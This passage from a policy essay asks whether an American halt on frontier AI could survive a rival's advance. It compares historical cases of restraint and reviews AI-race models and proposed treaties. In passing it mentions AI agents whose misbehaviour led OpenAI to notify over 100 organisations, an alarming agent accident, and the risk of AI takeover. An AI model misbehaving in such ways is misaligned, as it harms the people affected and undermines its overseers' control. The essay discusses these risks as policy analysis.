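Prestige was also a weaker argument than it had been after Sputnik because the United States already dominated the market for subsonic jets. Boeing's 747 had entered service in 1970, so airlines would still buy American aircraft even if Concorde succeeded. Concorde failed commercially, with only fourteen entering airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Congress could not know this in 1971, but it had good reason to suspect that the rivals' lead in supersonic airliners was worth little.

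American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* suggests that the leadership argument might have prevailed if the project had been further along, with more money and jobs at stake. The government had already spent about $1 billion, and the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink. But no airline or passenger depended on the aircraft yet.

### Biological weapons after Sverdlovsk

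In 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, turned this policy into a treaty obligation. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme.

An anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk on 2 April 1979. It affected 94 people and killed at least 64, according to PBS's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*. Carter administration officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while Moscow blamed infected meat. The news reached the West slowly and in fragments, so it was less sudden than Sputnik. Washington asked Moscow for more information and raised the matter at a Geneva conference reviewing the treaty. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman first called the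 Soviet explanation "plausible", but senior officials later said they were not satisfied.

Under President Reagan, Sverdlovsk became a major part of the American case that Moscow was violating the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, officials combined it with accusations that Soviet allies had used a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, a 1986 memo, mentions many American protests. That year Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the treaty could not be fixed and that advances in biotechnology had made such weapons militarily important. His argument might have led to an American weapons programme, but the government instead increased defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

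The full extent of the cheating became public only after the Cold War. In 1989 a Soviet defector described the programme to British intelligence, and London and Washington at first pressed Moscow in private. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a large biological weapons programme and said he had ordered it shut down. Later evidence raised doubts about whether the Russian military had complied, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. By then, Washington was more worried about unemployed Soviet scientists selling their knowledge, and it paid many of them to do civilian research.

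The treaty held even though, as The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* notes, it had no formal system for checking compliance. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it could rely on nuclear weapons, rather than biological ones, to deter a biological attack. Many officers also regarded biological weapons as slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and an accident that killed dozens of people near a Soviet plant did not make them more appealing.

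A comparison with chemical weapons suggests that the treaty nevertheless mattered. The United States had also stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, but no treaty then prohibited their production. In December 1987 the Reagan administration resumed production, citing the Soviet stockpile, but it continued to observe the treaty's ban on biological weapons. The treaty may not fully explain the difference, since American commanders considered chemical weapons more usable and wanted to be able to retaliate in kind.

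### South Korea without the bomb

South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. It had begun a secret nuclear weapons programme earlier that decade because it feared the United States would leave, but the programme failed under American pressure. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, first tested a nuclear device in October 2006 and has conducted five more tests since.

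Most South Koreans tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In a Gallup Korea survey of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, 65 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Support was 78 per cent among backers of the conservative opposition and 60 per cent among backers of the ruling party. The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) reported a record 80 per cent in favour that February, compared with 54.8 to 76.2 per cent in the institute's earlier polls since 2010. Some of the gap between the two organisations may come from how they treat undecided people, as the answers for and against in Asan's 2025 poll added up to 100 per cent.

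Polls differ on how firm this support is. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a government research body, support fell from about 60 per cent to 36–37 per cent when the question mentioned sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. In Asan's 2026 poll, 63 per cent wanted the weapons even if South Korea faced sanctions, and 52 per cent wanted them even if American troops left. Attitudes may have hardened in three years, or the wording may account for much of the difference.

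KINU's researchers concluded that domestic politics had shaped this opinion more than North Korean threats had, NK News reported. Even among Gallup respondents who did not think North Korea might start a war, 58 per cent wanted a South Korean bomb.

People closer to power are much more cautious. Cha (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, describes a 2024 survey of officials, legislators, scholars and business leaders by CSIS, the Washington think tank. Only 34 per cent favoured nuclear weapons, while 53 per cent were opposed and 13 per cent uncertain. Opponents mostly feared international condemnation, damage to the country's reputation and sanctions. In a CSIS survey that ended in October 2025, 75 per cent were opposed or uncertain (Dang, 2026, *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*).

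President Lee Jae-myung gave similar reasons in June 2026. He said South Korea depends on exports and "cannot survive" severe sanctions, according to the AFP report *Lee* (2026), carried by The Star. He also expected Japan and Taiwan to follow if Seoul went nuclear. South Korea's leaders act on their own estimate of the sanctions risk, which some people think is exaggerated. A European Union source once told reporters that Brussels would probably only criticize Seoul verbally, according to The Washington Times (2025), and India and Pakistan became nuclear powers without major economic damage, though their economies depend far less on trade than South Korea's.

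The other main reason for restraint is the American promise to defend South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the two governments created a Nuclear Consultative Group to give Seoul more say in nuclear planning. President Yoon also reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the text published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Three months earlier, he had mused that South Korea could quickly build its own nuclear weapons. Cha thinks Washington made the agreement partly to keep Seoul from doing so.

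Cha's survey gives an idea of how much depends on this guarantee. Of those opposed to nuclear weapons, 51 per cent would change their minds if the United States proved unreliable, for example by withdrawing its ground troops. If nobody else changed sides, the share in favour would become:

34 + (0.51 × 53) ≈ 61 per cent

A minority position among the elite would thus become a clear majority. The later survey suggests that a decision by Japan to go nuclear might have an even larger effect than a cut in American forces. The American guarantee seems to matter less to the general public. In Asan's 2026 poll, trust that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by ten points to 59 per cent, yet support for a South Korean bomb also rose.

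The guarantee came under strain in 2026. Washington moved air-defence missiles from South Korea to the Middle East during the war with Iran (Cha and Govella, *Why Japan and South Korea Won’t Go Nuclear*, 2026). On 16 August President Trump ordered the Pentagon to scale back joint exercises, describing North Korea as "unthreatening and respectful" (Sohn and Lee, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, 2026). In September the opposition's leader in parliament promised to look for ways to strengthen nuclear deterrence (The Korea Times, *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence*, 2026). The allies then postponed their main annual defence meeting to 2027 (Hwang, *S. Korea-US defense chiefs to meet in December as SCM delayed*, 2026).

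Seoul has kept to its position so far. Jeong's *National Statement* (2026), given at a treaty conference that April, called non-proliferation "not just a legal constraint, but a strategic imperative" for South Korea. Sohn and Lee responded to the summer's events by arguing for a larger Korean role in using American weapons, which would be another substitute for a Korean bomb.

### Gene-edited babies

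In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. Any change would also pass to their descendants. Many countries already prohibited such editing, and so did Chinese ethical guidelines from 2003, though the guidelines carried no serious penalty.

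The idea of a race with China was familiar in this field. Two years earlier, when Chinese doctors first injected a patient with CRISPR-edited cells, the American immunologist Carl June had told *Nature* that the trial would set off "Sputnik 2.0". He Jiankui's announcement was more dramatic, but hardly anyone in America called for the country to produce its own edited baby. The organisers of the international summit in Hong Kong where he presented his work called the announcement "deeply disturbing", and more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned it.

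A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and a Chinese law that took effect in 2021 made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on edited babies. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee and urged national regulators not to allow further attempts.

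The United States had an early chance to loosen its limits. Since 2015, a clause in Congress's annual budget laws had stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. A House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft in 2019, but the full committee put it back that June, six months after He's announcement.

One scientist did try to follow him. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed such pregnancies.

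He Jiankui had made restraint easy to defend. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects against HIV, and the twins' cells probably did not all carry the same changes. The experiment was also unnecessary, since clinics could already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to keep him from infecting his child. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Researchers who wanted to use CRISPR could treat patients without altering their descendants, and countries did compete on those treatments.

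No country thought it would lose power or money soon by holding back on embryo editing, so this was a mild test of restraint. The test may become harder, because American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to study the technique. One of them, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million. Its founders said they would first establish that the technique was safe.

### Four survivals and three collapses

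The table sets these cases beside the three collapses. Several entries are judgements that another reader could reasonably change.

| Case | Outcome | Did leaders expect little benefit? | Was there a substitute? | Did binding law require restraint? | Did most of the elite favour restraint? | Did the shock display the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Held | Many did | Yes, ordinary jets | No | Split | No |
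| Biological weapons, 1979–92 | Held | Mostly | Yes, nuclear deterrence and defensive research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea since 2006 | Held so far | No | Yes, the American guarantee | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Held so far | Yes, for now | Yes, embryo testing | In many countries | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Collapsed | Disputed | Disputed, atomic bombs | No | Split | No |
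| Test moratorium, 1961 | Collapsed | No | Partly, existing warheads | No | Split | Partly, through fallout |
| Pakistan, 1998 | Collapsed | No | No | No | No | No |

The idea that people give up only useless technologies explains reasonably well why restraint survived in three of the four cases. It doesn't explain South Korea's restraint, because a bomb would have an obvious use against a hostile nuclear neighbour. Restraint can also survive without a rival's technology revealing a new danger, since Concorde and the Tu-144 had revealed none when Congress voted.

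Law separates the collapses from the survivals better. None of the three collapses involved breaking a binding treaty or statute, while law supported restraint in all the survivals except the airliner. But law did not stop the Soviet Union from making biological weapons or North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries may also write a restraint into law because they already find it easy to accept. Elite agreement has a similar problem, and elites did not agree on the airliner, which Congress stopped by narrow margins.

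Having a substitute comes closest to separating the cases where restraint survived from those where it didn't, because all four survivals had one. But if "substitute" means only an alternative that leaders accepted, it partly restates the outcome it is supposed to explain. In 1949, for example, Truman's scientific advisers thought atomic bombs were an adequate substitute for the hydrogen bomb, and his military advisers disagreed. South Korea offers better evidence, because many members of its elite say in advance that they would change their minds if the substitute disappeared.

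Seven cases cannot establish any of this. Suppose that a feature appeared in four of the seven cases purely at random. There are 35 ways to choose four cases from seven, so it would match the four survivals exactly once in 35 tries. With five independent features, the chance that at least one would match is:

1 − (34/35)^5 ≈ 13 per cent

With twenty features to choose from, the figure would be about 44 per cent, and a historian could easily think of twenty. The problem is worse in practice because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. The cases also differ in how severely they tested restraint. Losing the market for fast airliners was much less frightening than facing a hostile nuclear power.

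On most of these features, frontier AI looks more like the cases where restraint collapsed. Companies and armed forces expect large benefits from it, and no binding law or treaty limited its capability in early December 2026. Elites were split, with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supporting limits while the president and the House speaker opposed slowing down. AI does resemble biological weapons and gene editing in that accidents can show how dangerous it is. But the accident that alarmed people in 2026 involved American AI agents, whereas a new Chinese model is mostly evidence of its maker's success.

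The United States also has no obvious substitute for more capable AI. Less capable AI would meet many commercial needs, but perhaps not the need to defend against a rival's stronger systems. A smaller ally might rely on the United States for that defense, as South Korea does for nuclear protection, but the United States has no stronger ally to rely on.

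## When would a rival's advance justify ending a halt?

A rival's advance would justify ending a halt if the danger of falling decisively behind exceeded the danger added by racing again. A single impressive foreign model would rarely show that. Even if it sharply raised the chance of a decisive foreign lead, that chance could still be too small to justify racing, and racing against a close rival could itself be more dangerous. The case for resuming would be strongest if the rival kept improving during the halt without American models to copy and its lead would be hard to reverse.

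### Political pressure and strategic need

Whether a leader can withstand political demands to end a halt is a separate question from whether ending it would make the country safer. In late 1957 Eisenhower faced loud demands for more missiles, but secret reconnaissance photographs gave him little reason to meet them. In the 1970s the secret Soviet biological weapons programme gave other members of the Biological Weapons Convention a possible reason to reconsider their own restraint, but there was no public pressure to do so because hardly anyone knew about the programme.

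An AI laboratory could make its most important advance with a model it never released. If a government that had halted its own work learned of the advance through its intelligence agencies, it might have good reason to resume, even if nobody in the press was calling for it.

### What a model release can reveal

Outsiders can test a rival's released models, but the rival may have stronger ones it has not released, so the tests show only its minimum capability. Comparing a released model with American ones gives an estimate of the gap, and a series of releases shows how fast the gap is changing.

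The estimates vary a good deal. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Three weeks earlier, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang had estimated the American lead over Chinese laboratories at six to nine months.

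Even a precise figure for how far Chinese models trail American ones would describe the gap while American companies are moving at full speed. The pseudonymous tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from America through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The release of a Chinese model does not show how large each part is.

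If much of China's progress derives from American work, a halt would slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that pacing would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A Chinese model released well into a halt, and clearly above the agreed level, would therefore be much stronger evidence of independent progress than Kimi K3 was, because there would be no American model of that strength to copy.

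A release is also weak evidence of how widely the rival can use its model. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train a competitive one. But that country would find it harder to deploy the model across its economy or to try as many research approaches.

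### A worked example

Every number in this example is an illustration, and nobody has measured any of them. Let p be the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead during the halt, meaning one large enough to dominate the country militarily or economically. Let L be the loss if that happens. Let q be the chance of catastrophe that racing would add, and C the cost of that catastrophe. Assume for now that resuming would completely remove the danger of a decisive foreign lead. Resuming then pays if:

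p × L > q × C

If L is 40, q is 10 per cent and C is 100, racing adds an expected loss of 10, while the halt has an expected loss of 40 × p. Resuming is therefore better only if p is above 25 per cent.

Suppose the government initially puts p, the probability that the rival is close to a decisive lead, at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. The rival then releases a model, and officials judge that the release was three times as likely if the rival is close to such a lead as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 19, so p rises to 3/22, or about 14 per cent.

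The danger has almost tripled, from 5 to 14 per cent, and newspapers would be right to report a big change. But the government should keep the halt, because 14 per cent is still well below the 25 per cent threshold. Reaching that threshold from 5 per cent would take evidence about 6.3 times (19/3) as likely if the rival is close as if it is not.

An official's conclusion depends as much on the initial estimate as on the news. An official who began at 10 per cent would reach exactly 25 per cent after the same release. A second release that was independent of the first and equally strong evidence would move the less worried official from 14 to 32 per cent. But releases are seldom independent, since two Chinese models may both be strong because of the same American one.

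### Changing the assumptions

The threshold is q × C / L, so it moves a long way when any of these numbers changes.

| Change to the example | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| A decisive foreign lead is as bad as catastrophe (L = 100) | 10% |
| A decisive foreign lead does half as much harm (L = 20) | 50% |
| A close race doubles the added risk (q = 20%) | 50% |
| Resuming removes only half the danger of a foreign lead | 50% |
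| The rival would run most of the risk anyway (q = 4%) | 10% |

The least realistic assumption is that resuming removes the danger of a foreign lead. A country that resumed could still lose the race, and its decision might make the rival speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains.

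News that the rival is close can also raise q, because developers in a tight contest have more reason to skip safety work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar effect in a simulated race and found that falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. People in a stylised game are a weak guide to governments, but a country that ended a halt after a rival had overtaken it would be racing from behind, and could add more risk than if it had never stopped. If the release in the example raised q from 10 to 15 per cent, the threshold would rise to 37.5 per cent, and p would be 24 points below it, compared with 20 before the news.

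Other considerations favour resuming. If the rival will build dangerous AI regardless, much of the risk of catastrophe exists with or without the halt, and q includes only the risk that a second racer would add. Safety research done during a halt should also lower q, so a release that could not justify ending a new halt might justify ending one that had lasted several years.

A government also does not have to choose immediately between halting and racing. It could wait for more evidence, though it might lose ground meanwhile, resume at a limited pace, or put pressure on the rival. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently second, and wants Washington to be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

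### Can it be dangerous to know how close a rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. All teams have the same level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind another team winning and ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

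When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

leader's safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

In a formal model of an AI race, a leader who is far ahead can maintain full safety, because a follower would have to take absurd risks to overtake it. If the lead is only 0.3 and teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2 (µ = 2), there is no risk of disaster if teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public.

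In this model, a release that reveals a close race makes disaster more likely. But the teams choose their safety level only once, know their rivals' capabilities exactly, and cannot negotiate or halt. The model therefore helps explain why q might rise after a shock, but it does not settle whether a country should end a halt.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version the better performer does not always win, and its chance depends on how decisive the race is (m):

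chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

Here d is the lead in performance after subtracting safety, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. States therefore gain much more from cutting corners on safety when the race is highly decisive.

States that learn they are far apart may compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. In the researchers' simulation, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. They expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures and the remaining steps become clear. If that holds for AI, news of a rival's progress would become more dangerous as the race neared its end.

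Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as their main historical example. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they did not have, the US Air Force believed America was far behind, and America built hundreds of missiles. They suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented this build-up. Disclosure could plausibly have changed the Air Force's view, but Eisenhower had better evidence, and the build-up was well under way before Sputnik.

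A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids using a risky technology until it catches up. Between bitter enemies, however, a wide gap can increase the risk because a desperate laggard may gamble, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of a model by Stafford and others.

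### When self-interest supports a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks when pausing is in a state's own interest. Two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which improves their chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win. The decision depends on K, the cost of losing control of AI as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if:

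K ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

It should pause even while its rival races if:

K ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

P is the state's chance of winning when it and its rival behave alike. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. B measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. The table sets W at 1, so the winner takes everything, and B at 1.5, as in the paper's main example.

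| The state's position | K needed if the rival pauses | K needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Clear leader (P = 88%) | Any | 1.4 |
| Level (P = 50%) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Clear laggard (P = 12%) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In this model, a rival's advance can give a state a real strategic reason to end a halt, even though the danger of AI is unchanged. Suppose a state thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. As the clear leader, it should pause even if its rival races. Once the rival draws level, it should keep pausing only if the rival does too. When the ratio of harm to gain is between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states can settle into either a mutual pause or a mutual race, depending on trust.

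The result is sensitive to how much racing helps. If states were twice as uncertain whether the technology would work, B would be 0.75 and the figure of 8.9 would fall to 2.2.

"Pausing" in this model is also closer to careful development than to a lasting halt, because one of the two states still ends up building superintelligence safely, a benefit that a halt with no end date would give up. The 15 per cent risk rests on surveys of researchers, whose forecasts could be far off. The game has only one round, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out elections and other domestic politics, which create the pressure that follows a shock. Some of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

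Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the players react to each other over time. Two firms choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at its own steady speed, g. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on the hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

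- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that level and (1 − g) × α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot.

In one example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival responds, so a halting country would need to know both how far its rival has advanced and how it is reacting.

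Two firms can sustain pacing by threatening that if either departs from the agreed speed, both will race from then on. In the worked example, a country might therefore have reason to end a halt after a breach even when p is below the threshold, because a rival that expects no response has less reason to comply. The threat has this effect only on a rival that has agreed to hold back, and carrying it out exposes both sides to the danger they wanted to avoid.

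Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can undermine pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if firms reveal their internal capabilities quickly enough, since a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about rivals increases risk, but the teams in their model had no agreement to protect. Information about a close rival may therefore be necessary during a joint halt, even if it may be harmful in an open race. Fudenberg and Koh built their model for profit-seeking companies and only suggest that it might also apply to the United States and China.

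### Forethought's compute argument

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can accept slower frontier research because its main advantage is compute. He estimates that the US leads China by a few months in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. Wang estimates about seven times as much.

Parrack first questions whether pacing would slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to improve their security. Without those improvements, China could steal much of the American lead overnight.

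He estimates that a leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times faster when both sides' models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, and it is close to a square-root rule (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). The American laboratory could therefore match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security.

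Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including AI systems defending against cyberattacks. If China put half its compute into research and America spent the same amount, the ratio of what remained would be:

(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17

This argument is about pacing and does not fully apply to a halt. A halted country would still have more AI workers, but it would not be using its research advantage while the rival improved. Having more workers would help less and less if the rival's systems became much more capable.

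The depth of the slowdown matters even under pacing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping research on AI capabilities at 15 per cent of a company's compute. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. In their example, the company starts with 64 per cent of its compute on such research. Under the square-root rule, cutting that to 15 per cent would roughly halve research speed. The American laboratory would go from 1.9 times the speed of a Chinese one to about 0.9 times, if the Chinese laboratory made no cuts.

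Parrack himself raises three objections: China might pool its compute when America could not, export controls might fail, and America might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling is a serious possibility. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and that it probably has enough to match the scale of leading American training runs. The essay predicts that this will become harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips. On Parrack's figures, if the largest American laboratory held a quarter of the country's compute, it would have 2.25 times as much as all of China, and its advantage in research speed would shrink from 1.9 to 1.5, which is still useful.

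If export controls failed, the argument would suffer more, because the compute advantage itself would shrink. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from nine to three, and the ratio between laboratories fell in proportion, American research would be only about 1.1 times as fast as Chinese research.

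### Could America recover a lost lead?

An accidental loss of the lead would matter less if America could catch up. With research 1.9 times as fast as China's, an American laboratory six months behind would close the gap in about seven months. That calculation assumes both sides' models are equally useful for research, which would not be true if one side were well ahead.

Opponents of slowing down rely on this point. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril. Thiessen writes that during the Cold War America could always catch up in missiles by building them faster. Brose argues that a leader's AI could keep improving faster than a lagging country's, so that a lost lead is "never recoverable". Thiessen attributes this to better AI helping to build better AI. Brose has a commercial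 interest, since Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, but the mechanism is plausible, and Amodei cites the same process as a reason for pacing.

The disagreement is partly about whether better models speed up the leader's research more than America's extra compute speeds up its own, which nobody can yet determine. If they do, the gap would keep growing; otherwise, America could catch up. The answer may change as AI does a larger share of the research.

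Even a permanent lead in AI would not automatically mean domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military superiority when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

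That last question limits Brose's argument. Rapid self-improvement makes a foreign lead more harmful, which raises L, but it also makes the race more decisive and AI harder to control, which raises q. If losing control of AI would be at least as bad for America as Chinese dominance, C is at least as large as L, and the threshold is at least q. Someone who wants to end a halt at the first sign of a lost lead must therefore believe that racing adds almost no risk of catastrophe, or that Chinese dominance would be far worse than losing control of AI.

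## What could help a halt survive the next shock?

A halt would have the best chance of surviving a shock if it were already law, if the public expected strong foreign models, and if trusted evaluators could test a new model within days. No state has adopted a halt to frontier AI, so nobody has tried these measures on one. Published plans for a halt cover catching a rival that cheats in far more detail than withstanding pressure at home. Barriers that keep a false alarm from ending a halt could also delay the response to a real threat, and no plan fully solves this problem.

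### What the published plans leave out

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict research into better algorithms and ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1.

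The draft treats domestic politics mainly as an obstacle to adopting the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, but believe it would follow if leaders understood the danger. Once the treaty was in force, only a consensus of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could weaken it. Scher and colleagues say this rule makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures". It would stop one government from loosening the limits for everyone, but that government could still leave or secretly cheat. The articles on disputes, enforcement and withdrawal do not cover what a government should tell its public after a rival's release.

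MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) discusses whether an agreement to halt could last for decades. It compares the halt to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. This is a serious weakness in domestic politics, because a successful halt would keep the danger of superintelligence hypothetical, while voters could see and use a rival's new model.

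*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Its summary promises international institutions that will not collapse under "geopolitical rivalries", but does not explain how a government would resist pressure from its own voters or opposition.

A newer plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a US–China deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of its contributors, the scenario assumes that America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave naturally. That assumption removes most of the problem of domestic pressure. The contributor still calls the deal's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, citing the end of the New START nuclear treaty and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal. The plan is to finish the necessary safety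 work within a decade or two, but several shocks could come in that time.

### Putting the halt in law

A halt would be harder to abandon if it were written into law. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes votes in both houses of Congress. That delay would give evaluators time to test the rival's model and supporters time to organise. The best evidence is that the United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987, when no treaty barred it from doing so, but kept to the treaty banning biological ones. Military commanders also wanted chemical weapons more, which may explain part of the difference.

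A treaty alone would be easier to abandon than one backed by a statute. Scher and colleagues note that the United States left a missile treaty of unlimited duration in 2019, citing Russian violations. If a statute imposed the same limit as the treaty, a president who left the treaty would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the statute. Withdrawal and resumption clauses could add further steps.

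Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president could not simply impose a halt. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. These obstacles are good reasons to doubt that a halt will be adopted, but some of them would also make an adopted halt harder to remove.

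A law could also bind the United States more tightly than its rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for a defence policy institute, argue that Beijing wants international AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to enforce the rules while the Communist Party makes sure nobody follows them in China. Soviet cheating on biological weapons shows that a government can break an arms control agreement in this way. The risk of cheating is an argument for inspections as well as against a treaty, but a statute without inspections would be hard to defend after a shock.

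A law can also fail without being repealed if a president interprets it narrowly, declines to enforce it, or uses an emergency exemption. Congress could make this harder by requiring the president to publish every exemption and letting each one expire unless Congress renews it.

### Warning the public in advance

When the halt begins, a government that expects foreign progress could publicly forecast when Chinese models will probably pass the agreed limit and explain that this alone would not end the halt. A strong Chinese release would then confirm the forecast instead of seeming to expose official complacency, as Sputnik and Kimi K3 did.

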